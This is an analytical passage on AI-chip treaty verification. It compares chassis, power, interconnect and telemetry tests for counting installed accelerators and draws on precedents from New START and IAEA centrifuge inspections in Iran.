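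A one-gigabit link makes training 17 times slower if the groups of chips exchange data after every step, but hardly slows it if they exchange data after every 500 steps. Real systems can reduce the delay further by compressing the data or sending it while the chips keep computing. However, copies trained separately for long periods diverge, so the groups may need more computing to get an equally good model. It is less clear how well these methods would work for the largest frontier models. A developer with a free choice would still want the fast network, but one trying to get around a treaty might accept the slower one.

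No speed threshold can cover this kind of training without also covering ordinary internet connections. The draft's condition about chips "networked to perform workloads together" covers it because the condition applies at any speed. But to use it, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, which is much harder to find out than how they are wired.

The draft's memory limit also restricts how large a model each group can train on its own. With a common training method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes of accelerator memory, so a group with 1,280 gigabytes could train its own copy of a model with at most about 80 billion parameters. Scher and colleagues write that they included the limit to prevent illicit distributed training, presumably by keeping each hidden group too small to hold a very large model. An owner could spread one copy over several groups, but those groups would then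 need fast links between them.

### Chips that serve models

Accelerators that run finished models for users don't have to work together in such large numbers. On the Galaxy, a group of 4, 8, 16 or 32 accelerators serves one copy of a model, and several groups can run side by side on the same machine. Small models can run on a single accelerator.

Suppose a hall contains 10,000 eight-GPU servers, each running its own copy of a model, and the connections between servers are too slow to meet the test. The scale-out version would classify all 80,000 GPUs as stored, even though they were processing queries around the clock. The scale-up version would count them as installed if each server used its NVLink fabric, but not if every GPU served a small model by itself with NVLink disabled.

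This is a minor fault if the treaty is meant only to limit large training runs, but a serious one if it is meant to limit the total amount of AI work a country can do. A location test would catch most of these chips. Large cloud companies usually place thousands of AI chips in the same data centre even when they mainly serve models, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

### Checking the connections

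Inspectors can see much of a scale-out network. Even two racks can need hundreds of optical cables, so a hall with a network looks different from one without. Tracing every cable in a large hall would take a long time, but inspectors could follow a random sample from the accelerators to the switches. Verifying the network's speed would be harder, because an operator can slow or disable a port with a command and restore it after the inspectors leave.

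The physical parts therefore make a better test than the settings. Optical transceivers are small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light. If a treaty required the owner to remove them, inspectors could seal the empty ports. Reconnecting a large cluster would then mean breaking thousands of seals and refitting thousands of parts, which should give other countries some warning. A scale-up fabric inside a rack is harder to seal off because its switches and connections arrive as part of the rack. Inspectors would have to remove the switch trays or rely on the owner's software.

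A network map also reveals more than a list of serial numbers, because it shows how large a training run the owner could attempt. At a site that rents out accelerators, the list of partitions may show how many each customer has. Inspectors could reduce this disclosure by recording only the size of each connected group and whether it exceeds the limit.

### Counting groups instead of chips

Another weakness of the interconnect test, which the server and power tests do not share, is that a chip's status can change because of something that happens far away from it. Suppose a country has two separate clusters of 60,000 H100s, each below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. If technicians join them with one fast enough link, all 120,000 chips become part of a cluster above the threshold, and removing the link reverses the change.

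Under New START, by contrast, the parties counted launchers one by one, and whether a launcher was deployed depended on its own contents, purpose and location. Loading a missile into one silo did not change the status of the silo next door. The nearest thing to a group was a submarine, whose launch tubes could count as deployed only after the submarine had entered the water. But the shipyard fixes the number of tubes when it builds the submarine, and each tube still needed its own missile to count.

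A cluster has no fixed size, so its owner can keep changing the unit that inspectors are supposed to count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes fixing the size in hardware, using chips that communicate quickly within a predefined "pod" but have severely limited connections to anything outside it. A more flexible design would cap the number of chips that can join together, or the total bandwidth between them, and let authorities adjust the cap for each owner.

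With fixed pods, inspectors could count pods much as they counted launchers, and connecting two buildings would no longer change the status of every chip inside them. A treaty could depend on the bandwidth limits only once they were built into the chips, so older accelerators would need another rule. The limits would also have to be tight enough to stop low-communication training methods, which need very little bandwidth between groups of chips.

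## Test four: the chip reports through telemetry

Under a telemetry test, an accelerator would count as installed once it had sent data about itself. Inspectors could do much of the work remotely, whereas to check servers, power or cables they have to visit a site or install instruments there. Large operators already collect such data to find faults and idle machines. Most of the problems with this test arise because an accelerator can run normally without sending anything outside its building.

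### Four channels

The data can travel through four channels, each with its own requirements:

| Channel | What it needs | Who receives the data | What it shows | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on the server | A running server | The operator | Identity, power, use, state of the NVLink fabric | The operator |
| Management controller | Standby power and the management network | The operator | Parts list, temperatures, whether the main power is on | The operator |
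| Manufacturer's fleet service | A running server with an outside connection | The manufacturer and the operator | Identity, power, use, rough location | Either of them |
| Attestation | A running accelerator and a route to the checker | Whoever checks the signature | A genuine chip with approved firmware | The operator, or a manufacturer that withdraws its certificate |

When a tray is switched off, its management controller can still report that it is off, while the other three channels stop. This report would be useful evidence if inspectors could trust it, but the owner controls the controller's network and often its firmware. The controller's parts list may also date from the last time the tray was on, and a technician could have removed an accelerator since then. A rack in a warehouse usually has no standby power, so its controllers don't report.

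An operator enrols each server in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's fleet service, by installing a small program, the agent, and giving it a token that links it to the operator's account. The server appears on a dashboard within about five minutes, according to the *Inventory* page of Nvidia's documentation for the service. The agent then sends data on the accelerators, NVLink and the network to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

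The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres or countries. The operator's agent supplies the zone's name, so an operator could label a server "Frankfurt" when it is somewhere else. The operator can also revoke tokens and choose how long the service keeps the data. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default of 365 days. A treaty would have to fix that period, because an operator could otherwise shorten it and lose records that inspectors wanted.

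### What a signature proves

Attestation is harder to fake than the other channels because the accelerator signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. NVIDIA describes the process in Fleet Intelligence roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks the accelerator for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The accelerator signs the measurements. A certificate on the chip links the signature to Nvidia.
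3. The agent sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created along with the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

In a sound design, the checker also sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so the owner can't replay an earlier answer. Fleet Intelligence runs the check once a day or on demand.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware was running at that moment, but not what program it was running. It also doesn't authenticate the rest of the telemetry, because the signature Nvidia describes covers the measurements, while the power and utilisation figures come from an agent on the owner's server. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest owner could modify the code to send invented figures, and the chip would still pass.

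The service accepts telemetry from Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A test that required a signed report through this service would therefore miss every H100, which is a Hopper chip and the unit most proposals use to measure computing capacity.

### Estimating location from delay

A signed reply can also give a rough location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, after subtracting the time the chip needs to sign, the distance in kilometres is at most

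200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t*.

A reply after 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the landmark. Using several landmarks narrows the area. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the company's version measures the delay to its own servers and is about as precise as other internet-based location services (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

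Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, and cite a rudimentary prototype that worked on H100s. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over ten million accelerators, the higher network estimate comes to $1.25 per chip per year.

An owner could send the chip's traffic on a detour to add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip might be. To make the chip appear closer than it is, the owner needs a faster route than the checker expects. A checker might assume only 50 kilometres of distance per millisecond of delay, because ordinary internet traffic follows indirect routes and waits at routers. A reply after 10 milliseconds would then suggest that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, but an owner with a direct private fibre could have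 put it 1,000 kilometres away. Using the physical limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond avoids this mistake but gives a less precise location. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the delay measurements.

Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's secret key the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer near the landmark, and that computer could answer in the chip's place while the real chip was anywhere else.

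Avellar and Grunewald also point out that the method works only once a chip is installed and networked in a data centre. A chip in a shipping container or a warehouse cannot respond to a challenge, so the checks would not detect smugglers who diverted it on the way. This is a gap in coverage for export controls, but it seems at first to be an advantage in a test for installation, since a chip that responds has power, working software and a network connection.

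The location adds little to such a test. A radius of 600 kilometres can help show which country's total a chip belongs to, but it can't distinguish a chip in a data hall from one on a test bench in the warehouse next door. Both would respond to the challenge.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's new requirement

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, could make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip security bills lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill, whose final text they expected to release in December.

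The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

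Even if the bill becomes law, it may not lead to any telemetry. The committee's text requires a "chip security mechanism", and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that location signals are only one of about four options. Periodic audits of the buyer's site would also qualify. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to require it. The most demanding option would make a GPU signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A treaty could use such a signal as a dated record of a chip's first start. However, the bill covers chips in foreign countries, so it would produce no such record for the many accelerators in the United States.

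In December 2025 Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence service as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that could read data from a GPU but not change its settings. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. Nvidia also said it would continue to check products at customers' sites.

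American export rules give customers another reason to accept the tool. New rules from November require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, expects delays and said his company would promise to use the tool if that helped it get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

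Fleet Intelligence now covers over 100,000 data centre GPUs worldwide, only slightly more than the roughly 83,000 accelerators at Meta's 150-megawatt site. A country that counted only the chips now in the service as installed would leave out most of its installed chips.

### What silence can mean

A valid signed report is strong evidence that a genuine chip is running. The absence of a report is weak evidence of anything, because it has at least four possible causes:

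- *Storage.* The chip is in a box, or in a rack without power.
- *Failure.* The chip, the agent or the outside connection has broken down.
- *Isolation.* The chip is working on a network that its owner deliberately keeps off the internet, as military and intelligence agencies often do.
- *Concealment.* The owner has blocked the reports to hide the chip's work.

Suppose that one in 200 working accelerators fails to report on a given day because of ordinary faults. In a country with ten million accelerators, that is 50,000 a day. Inspectors could not investigate each one, and an owner could hide several thousand chips among them. Inspectors could narrow the list by checking how long each chip has gone without reporting, since technicians fix most faults within days. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence stores the time of each machine's last check, according to its release notes. It also has an alert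 for lost contact with an agent, but this goes to the operator, who can mute it across the whole fleet. A treaty would have to require that the alert also go to inspectors.

If a treaty defined an installed chip as one that reports through telemetry, an owner could make a hall of 18,000 accelerators count as uninstalled by blocking its connection to the reporting service. The accelerators could carry on training a model over their internal network, so the owner would lose no computing time. This makes the telemetry test much easier to cheat than the power test. Under a measured-draw rule, an owner who wants a chip to count as stored has to stop using it, at least while the meter is recording.

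A grace period would not solve the problem. If a chip still counted as installed for 30 days after its last report, its owner could stop it from reporting, keep using it, and have it go uncounted indefinitely once the 30 days had passed.

### Presuming that silent chips are installed

A treaty could count every registered chip as installed unless its owner shows that it is in storage. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement takes a similar approach to broken chips.

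Take a country with a cap of 100,000 installed accelerators and 130,000 on its register:

| Group | Chips | Counted if only reports count | Counted if silence means installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending signed reports | 95,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| In a sealed, declared store | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Awaiting repair | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| On an isolated network | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Total | 130,000 | 95,000 | 110,000 |

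If only chips that report are counted, the country is 5,000 below its cap. If silent chips are presumed installed, it is 10,000 above and has to move 10,000 chips into a store that inspectors can check. Blocking more reports would not help, because the silent chips would still count.

The presumption works well for secret sites. The country's 12,000 isolated accelerators count against its allowance, and it doesn't have to explain what they are doing or even prove that they are running. Inspectors would need access only to the stores, which are less sensitive than working data centres.

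Honest owners would bear a burden. Amazon would have to prove that the racks in its warehouses are idle, and chips that fail in service would use up allowance until someone repaired them or certified that they were beyond repair. A treaty could ease this by exempting a small fixed percentage of registered chips for repairs. Owners could hide chips under this exemption, but only up to that percentage.

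The presumption also makes the reports less important. A chip counts as installed whether or not it reports, unless there is physical proof that it is in storage. Reports would still help inspectors in two ways. They would confirm that a chip on the register exists and is genuine, which leaves fewer chips to check by hand. A report from a chip declared as stored would also reveal a breach, unless inspectors had switched the chip on themselves to make sure it wasn't a replica. This would mostly catch careless cheats, because careful ones would block the report.

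Neither version finds chips that are missing from the register. An accelerator that a factory made in secret, or that smugglers removed from the records, sends no reports, and nobody expects any from it. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Officials could use it to notice which chips had stopped reporting and to pick some for random return requests, which also work for chips that have never been switched on. A complete registry would need resellers and foreign governments to cooperate, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all of them would.

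A treaty that limits reserves should instead count a chip as stored until it sends a signed report, because an owner with too many spare chips would benefit if silent ones counted as installed.

Another option is to build chips that cannot run without reporting, so that a missing report would mean the chip was off. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and control what it may do, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The processor could presumably also stop a chip that had missed its reports.

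Chip makers and customers are likely to object to that. NVIDIA's December 2025 announcement emphasised that its GPUs have no kill switches. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left telemetry requirements to a later feasibility study. A chip that stops when it loses contact would also shut down with every network fault, and whoever runs the reporting service would have power over other countries' data centres.

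### Confidentiality and the manufacturer

An installation test needs only the chip's identity, the time and a valid signature, but full telemetry reveals far more. Fleet Intelligence stores graphs of each machine's power use and utilisation, and a competitor with a year of those graphs could work out when a company was training models and on how many chips. Location checks can also limit what they disclose. Scher and Thiergart say one advantage of these checks is that they may reveal only a chip's general location, without anyone visiting the site.

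The signatures also depend on the manufacturer. Nvidia is an American company, and it makes the reference values, runs the checking service and controls the certificates. If China and the United States agreed to a cap and used Nvidia's service to count chips, China would have to trust Nvidia not to hide American chips from the count, pass data about Chinese sites to the US government, or withdraw certificates during a dispute. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) notes that Nvidia's location feature is a response to pressure from Washington and is already attracting scrutiny in Beijing. American officials would have the same doubts about reports from Huawei's Ascend chips.

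The parties could remove part of this dependence. Anyone with the manufacturer's public certificates can check a signature, so a joint body could keep the reference values on file and run its own checking service and landmarks. The parties would still have to trust the factory where each chip gets its secret key, because a manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could produce valid reports for chips that do not exist. Inspectors could watch that step if the manufacturer allowed it.

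Google usually owns the TPUs it makes. Its parent company, Alphabet, reportedly already tracks their location to protect them against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet therefore has the technical means to report on its chips, but it would be certifying its own compliance.

### Evidence and status under New START

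Under New START, a missile counted as deployed if it was in a launcher. The treaty's identifiers, notices and inspections provided evidence of a missile's status but did not determine it.

The separation mattered when evidence was missing or wrong. If an owner moved a missile out of its silo and forgot to send the notice, the missile was still non-deployed, and the owner had broken the rule on notices. The other side could complain about the missing notice without arguing about how many missiles were deployed. If the definition of an installed chip rested on telemetry, a missing report would change the count itself, and the owner could say it had complied.

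Russia stopped sending its notices after it suspended implementation of the treaty. The United States then knew less about Russian forces, but Russian missiles in their silos were still deployed. If the treaty had counted only reported missiles, Russia could have cut its deployed total to zero without moving any of them.

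## What the tests say about partial installations

A hypothetical site has 10,000 accelerators at different stages of installation. On-site storage holds 1,000 on loose modules and 1,500 in crated servers. In the data hall, 2,000 are in unpowered racks, 500 are in powered racks with neither a scale-up fabric nor a scale-out network, and 1,500 are in powered racks with a working scale-up fabric but no scale-out network. Another 3,300 are fully working, and technicians have removed the remaining 200 for repair. The owner uses reporting software only for the fully working accelerators and has switched it off for 300 of them.

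| Group | Chips | Chassis | Rack in computer room | Power | Scale-up fabric | Scale-out network | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose modules | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crated servers | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Racks without electricity | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Powered racks, no fabric or network | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Powered racks, fabric only | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
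| Fully working | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| Pulled for repair | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **8,800** | **7,300** | **5,300** | **4,800** | **3,300** | **3,000** |

The power column uses the live-circuit version of the test. The numbers are rounded, so they don't come to whole racks of 72.

If the treaty allowed this owner 5,000 installed accelerators, the owner would comply under either interconnect test or the telemetry test and exceed the cap under the other three. The test also determines how large a reserve the owner can hold. If the owner finished every installation and repair, it would have about 14% more working chips than the chassis count, but three times the scale-out count.

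The power test comes closest to counting the chips that can compute something today, and the scale-out test comes closest to counting those that can join one large training run.

Five other situations cut across these groups:

| Situation | Chassis or room | Live circuit | Scale-up fabric | Scale-out network | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack with one of nine switch trays missing | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |
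| New rack in burn-in | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed | Depends on whether the owner has started the software |
| Failed chip still in its rack | Installed | Installed | Stored | Installed | Stored |
| Cluster switched off, cables in place | Installed | Installed | Stored | Stored, if links must be active | Stored |
| Chip out for repair | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored |

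How much a wrong classification matters depends on what the chips can already do and how soon the owner could finish the work.

### Racks without networking

The 1,500 accelerators with a working fabric but no scale-out network can already train models, each within a single rack. The trays in a rack share memory over NVLink. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) explains that the service that sets up this sharing sends its own messages over ordinary Ethernet. The rack therefore needs its slow management network, but not the fast network between racks.

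Meta's planning figures imply that a GB200 accelerator trains models about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so a rack of 72 is equivalent to roughly 170 H100s. At full rated speed, that many H100s would pass 10²² operations, where Scher and colleagues' draft requires approval for a training run, in less than a day. They would reach 10²⁴, where the draft prohibits the run, in about ten weeks, though five or six months is more realistic because chips train well below their rated speed in practice. Memory would not be much of an obstacle. Even if each chip had only the 80 gigabytes of an H100, the rack could train a model of about 360 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter.

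The 1,500 chips fill about 21 racks. The owner might train one model across all 21 by using methods that exchange data only every few hundred steps and sending that data over the management network.

The 500 accelerators with neither kind of network can do less, but a tray of four could still serve a small model to users. A program that stays within one tray doesn't need the memory-sharing service, and Nvidia's communication libraries can also use PCIe, the standard connection between parts inside a computer. The owner might first have to disable NVLink in software, because on Nvidia's older eight-GPU boards programs stop with an error until the NVLink fabric is ready.

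If the missing parts are on site, connecting the racks is mostly manual work. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 1,152 switch-to-switch connections for a group of eight GB300 racks. If each of the 576 accelerators needs one more cable, and each cable takes ten minutes to fit and test, the job would take 288 hours of labour, or a little over a week for six technicians. Configuring and testing the network would take more time.

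If the parts are not on site, the wait could be much longer. McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of 800-gigabit optical transceivers will fall 40 to 60% short of demand through 2027. A network needs these transceivers to give each accelerator 800 gigabits per second, as Cisco's design does. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* traces the shortage to the laser chips inside the transceivers. Fusion Worldwide's *The real bottleneck in AI infrastructure isn't the GPU* gives lead times of 12 to 24 weeks for connectors and simple electrical parts, though the company distributes parts and gains when buyers worry about shortages.

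These figures make delays plausible, but they don't show a delay at any particular site. The well-documented cases of idle racks, at Amazon and Microsoft, involve electricity. No company appears to have named a site where finished racks stood unused for lack of switches, optics or cables. One reason may be that an owner with only half the planned transceivers could, for example, connect every rack at 400 gigabits per accelerator instead of 800. That would still exceed the 300-gigabit threshold in the Commerce Department's proposal.

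Completing the installation of the 2,000 accelerators in racks without electricity could take anywhere from a day to several years. If the hall has a spare circuit, electricians may need only hours to connect a rack. A site waiting for a large transformer faces an average lead time of about 128 weeks, according to webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026), and one American manufacturer has disclosed waits of five years in extreme cases. The racks look the same either way, so anyone estimating how fast the owner could break out also has to inspect the electrical supply.

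An incomplete rack is most like an empty silo under New START, because each lacks a part that its owner could add later. New START left empty silos out of the limit of 700 and counted them only toward the limit of 800, which was reasonable because an empty silo can't fire anything. Treating racks without a scale-out network the same way would leave out 2,000 of the imaginary site's accelerators, even though they can already do useful work and 1,500 of them can train large models.

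### Missing switch trays

A rack missing one of its nine switch trays loses little bandwidth. According to Nvidia's *Network Fabrics*, each accelerator has one NVLink connection to each of the rack's 18 switch chips. Removing a tray removes two of these connections, which cuts the accelerator's bandwidth from 1.8 to 1.6 terabytes per second. That is still about eight times the speed of the scale-out network in Cisco's design, counting both directions of traffic for each. Nvidia calls the fabric's default setting "adaptive bandwidth", which suggests that the fabric is meant to keep running at reduced speed.

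A rack missing one switch tray would fail Nvidia's deployment checklist, which requires all nine. If a treaty used that checklist to define a complete rack, an owner could remove 72 accelerators from the count by pulling one tray, even though they would work almost as well without it. Because losing one tray does so little harm, inspectors couldn't rely on removing just one to disable a rack's fabric.

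Even with all nine removed, the chips could still work together if the rack had a scale-out network, because Nvidia's communication libraries can use InfiniBand instead of NVLink. Training would be slower, and the chips would pass the scale-out version of the interconnect test but fail the scale-up version.

An owner with a spare switch tray could probably fit it and restart the fabric within a day. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that if operators restart only some of the trays, one type of NVLink traffic fails until they also restart the fabric's control software. An owner without a spare could wait months for a tray. Fusion Worldwide puts the lead time for power management chips, which networking equipment needs, at 20 to 40 weeks.

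Inspectors can count switch trays from the front of the rack, which is more reliable than reading link status. According to Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a link with the status "Unknown" may point to a fault in the accelerator, the switch tray or the cable cartridge that joins them. After a reset, an accelerator sometimes falsely reports a fabric fault although all its links are active, according to Nvidia's list of known issues. Operators then have to reset it again or wait about ten seconds before checking.

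Under New START, a silo with a missile inside counted as deployed even if some of its equipment had broken down.

### New racks in burn-in

A rack in burn-in can do anything a finished rack can, and the only steps left are reviewing the measurements and signing the handover. NVIDIA's checklist gives no standard duration for burn-in, so a treaty that exempted racks under test would have to set its own time limit. Without one, an owner could train a model for months and claim the rack was still in burn-in.

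A test based on measured power draw would be unreliable during the steps before burn-in. Nvidia's procedure requires the compute trays to be off while operators set up a backup for the machine that controls the cluster. Operators then cut the power again after each of two firmware updates. A rack's classification could therefore switch between installed and stored at least three times before the rack had done any work.

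The closest match in New START to a rack in burn-in is the test launcher, which the treaty left out of the deployed count but allowed only at test ranges. Burn-in is harder to confine to special sites because it usually happens in the hall where the rack will stay, next to racks already in production.

### Racks with some failed chips

A large installation almost always has some parts out of order. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* includes sample output from a cluster of seven racks. Complete racks would hold 504 accelerators on 126 trays, but the software finds 492 on 123 trays. One of the 492 has no working NVLink connection. The software still rates the fabric as healthy in all seven racks.

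The same output lists 54 of the 126 switch chips as missing links. Every accelerator connects to all 18 switch chips in its rack, so a missing tray leaves a gap on each of them. Since 54 is three times 18, the faults are probably in three racks, and the other four are complete. The seven racks could then have any of four counts:

| What the rule counts | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Every place in every rack | 504 |
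| Accelerators present | 492 |
| Accelerators with working NVLink | 491 |
| Accelerators in complete racks only | 288 |

The first three counts are within 3% of each other. The last leaves out 204 accelerators that are present, nearly all of them working, because their racks have gaps. An owner could exploit that rule by removing one tray of four accelerators from each rack, since the remaining 68 could keep working together. NVIDIA publishes recommended settings for groups of 68 and 64 accelerators.

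The count can also change without anyone touching the equipment. An NVLink fabric's default group lists only the accelerators that are currently healthy, so an inspector who copied the list on two different days might count 72 accelerators and then 71 in the same rack.

A failed accelerator can't work until technicians repair or replace it. This may take only a reset, or an hour or two if the site has a spare module. Under New START, a bomber that broke down at its home base still counted as deployed. A treaty could likewise count a failed chip in its rack as installed, with little disadvantage to the owner, since the 13 missing or faulty accelerators in Nvidia's sample are only 2.6% of the total.

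### Clusters that are switched off but intact

If the owner of the imaginary site switched off all 3,300 fully working accelerators and left everything connected, the accelerators could do no work, but nothing would be missing. Operators would have to restart the trays in a set order and then check the fabric. This might take about an hour for one rack, and they could restart many racks at once.

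These chips would count as stored under both the telemetry test and the measured-draw version of the power test, even though the owner could have the whole cluster running again the same day. The unpowered racks in the same hall, which hold 2,000 accelerators, would also count as stored under those tests, but they might be years from working. The two groups should presumably have different statuses, since only the unpowered racks would give other countries time to respond.

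New START's rule for missiles, which ignored alert status, fits this case well. Its rule for bombers would be easier to abuse if applied to chips. A country had to fly a bomber to a repair facility before it stopped counting as deployed, but if a treaty let an owner declare a data hall under repair, the owner could change the status of thousands of accelerators without moving any of them.

### Chips out for repair

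None of the tests counts as installed the 200 accelerators that technicians have removed from their servers. If the technicians had pulled whole compute trays instead of modules, the accelerators would still be in a chassis, and the chassis count would be 9,000 instead of 8,800.

If a site with 10,000 accelerators lists 200 as under repair, an inspector should ask why there are so many. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the site would replace about 45 a year, so 200 is more than four years' worth. The owner may be using the repair category to keep working accelerators out of the count, but there are also innocent explanations. New equipment may fail more often, or a batch may have a defect. In Nvidia's current racks, one fault can also take a two-chip module or a four-chip tray out of service. If every fault removed a whole tray, 50 faults would account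 for all 200 chips.

The site could recover its capacity long before the original chips came back. It has 1,000 accelerators on loose modules, and if these are compatible, technicians could use them to fill a gap the same day. The original chip might return from the manufacturer weeks later and be kept as a spare.

Removing an accelerator for repair is much like removing a missile for maintenance, which its owner had five days to report under New START. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, such notices were meant to help each side keep a running account of the other's deployed and non-deployed forces. However, accelerators are harder to track than missiles, which are large and can be fired from few places. A repaired accelerator fits in a suitcase and will run in any compatible server, including one that inspectors don't know about.

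### How inspectors counted centrifuges in Iran

In its reports on Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had to describe partial installations of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Workers put an empty casing in place, fit a rotor inside and connect the machine by pipes to others to form a cascade. They then pump out the air and feed in uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6).

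The agency didn't choose one of these steps as the moment when a centrifuge began to count. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a footnote gives three separate totals for the enrichment plant at Natanz on 31 May 2009:

| IAEA's wording | Centrifuges | Nearest equivalent for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| "being fed with UF6" | 4,920 | Racks running jobs |
| "installed and under vacuum" | 2,132 | Powered racks with no work |
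| "installed but not under vacuum" | 169 | Racks without electricity |

The three categories add up to 7,221 centrifuges. If a treaty had limited Iran to 5,000 installed centrifuges, Iran would have been just under the limit by the first total and far over it by the sum. Anyone drafting a cap therefore has to specify which categories count. The IAEA didn't have to, because it was reporting what its inspectors had found, and readers could add up the categories as they liked.

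Later reports covered other unfinished equipment. In early 2012 inspectors found 6,177 empty centrifuge casings in place at Natanz and 2,088 at a second plant, Fordow. The equivalent for accelerators would be racks full of servers with no chips in them. World Nuclear News' *Iran still not cooperating with IAEA* cites analysts who could not tell whether or when Iran would fit the rotors, and who saw the casings as a kind of warning.

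Centrifuges could also go from working to idle. The number being fed with gas at Natanz had dropped to 3,772 by 29 January 2010, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*. Because Iran had also disconnected some centrifuges in 11 cascades, the institute left 1,804 machines out of its total. That is 11 complete cascades of 164, so the institute apparently excluded every machine in an affected cascade, including those still connected. For accelerators, this would be like excluding a whole rack because technicians had pulled a few trays.

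By 2025 the IAEA was counting cascades as planned, installed or operating. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) lists 108 planned cascades at the main Natanz plant, of which 101 were installed and 82 were operating. A cascade counted as operating if Iran had fed it with UF6 "for enrichment of collected product".

Under this definition, a new cascade being tested isn't yet operating, because operators run gas through it and mix the outputs back together, leaving no product to collect. At Natanz's pilot plant, Iran was also testing 22 single centrifuges with gas without accumulating any enriched uranium. The same exemption is harder to justify for burn-in at a data centre. An owner might argue that nobody keeps the results of a stress test, but a model trained during a supposed stress test can be copied onto a disk and used, whereas recombined gas is no more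 useful than it was before the test.

The agency's treatment of unfinished cascades is less suitable for accelerators, because a count of complete racks would miss unfinished racks that are doing useful work. In one part of the main plant, Iran planned 18 cascades of a newer type. It had finished 11, was working on another, and had put a few centrifuges in each of the remaining six. The total for installed cascades includes only the 11 finished ones. But small groups of connected centrifuges can also enrich uranium. At the pilot plant, three research lines with cascades of between 4 and 88 machines produced about 200 kilograms of UF6 enriched to up to 2% in 14 weeks. The summary table leaves the number of cascades on those lines blank, and the machines appear only in the text.

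Inspectors had another check on the centrifuges that they would not have for chips, because enrichment produces material they can measure and computing does not. At Fordow, for example, the agency had verified all 432.3 kilograms of UF6 enriched to up to 60% that Iran had produced there since November 2022. If Iran had secretly run more of the installed cascades at a declared plant, the extra product might have revealed it.

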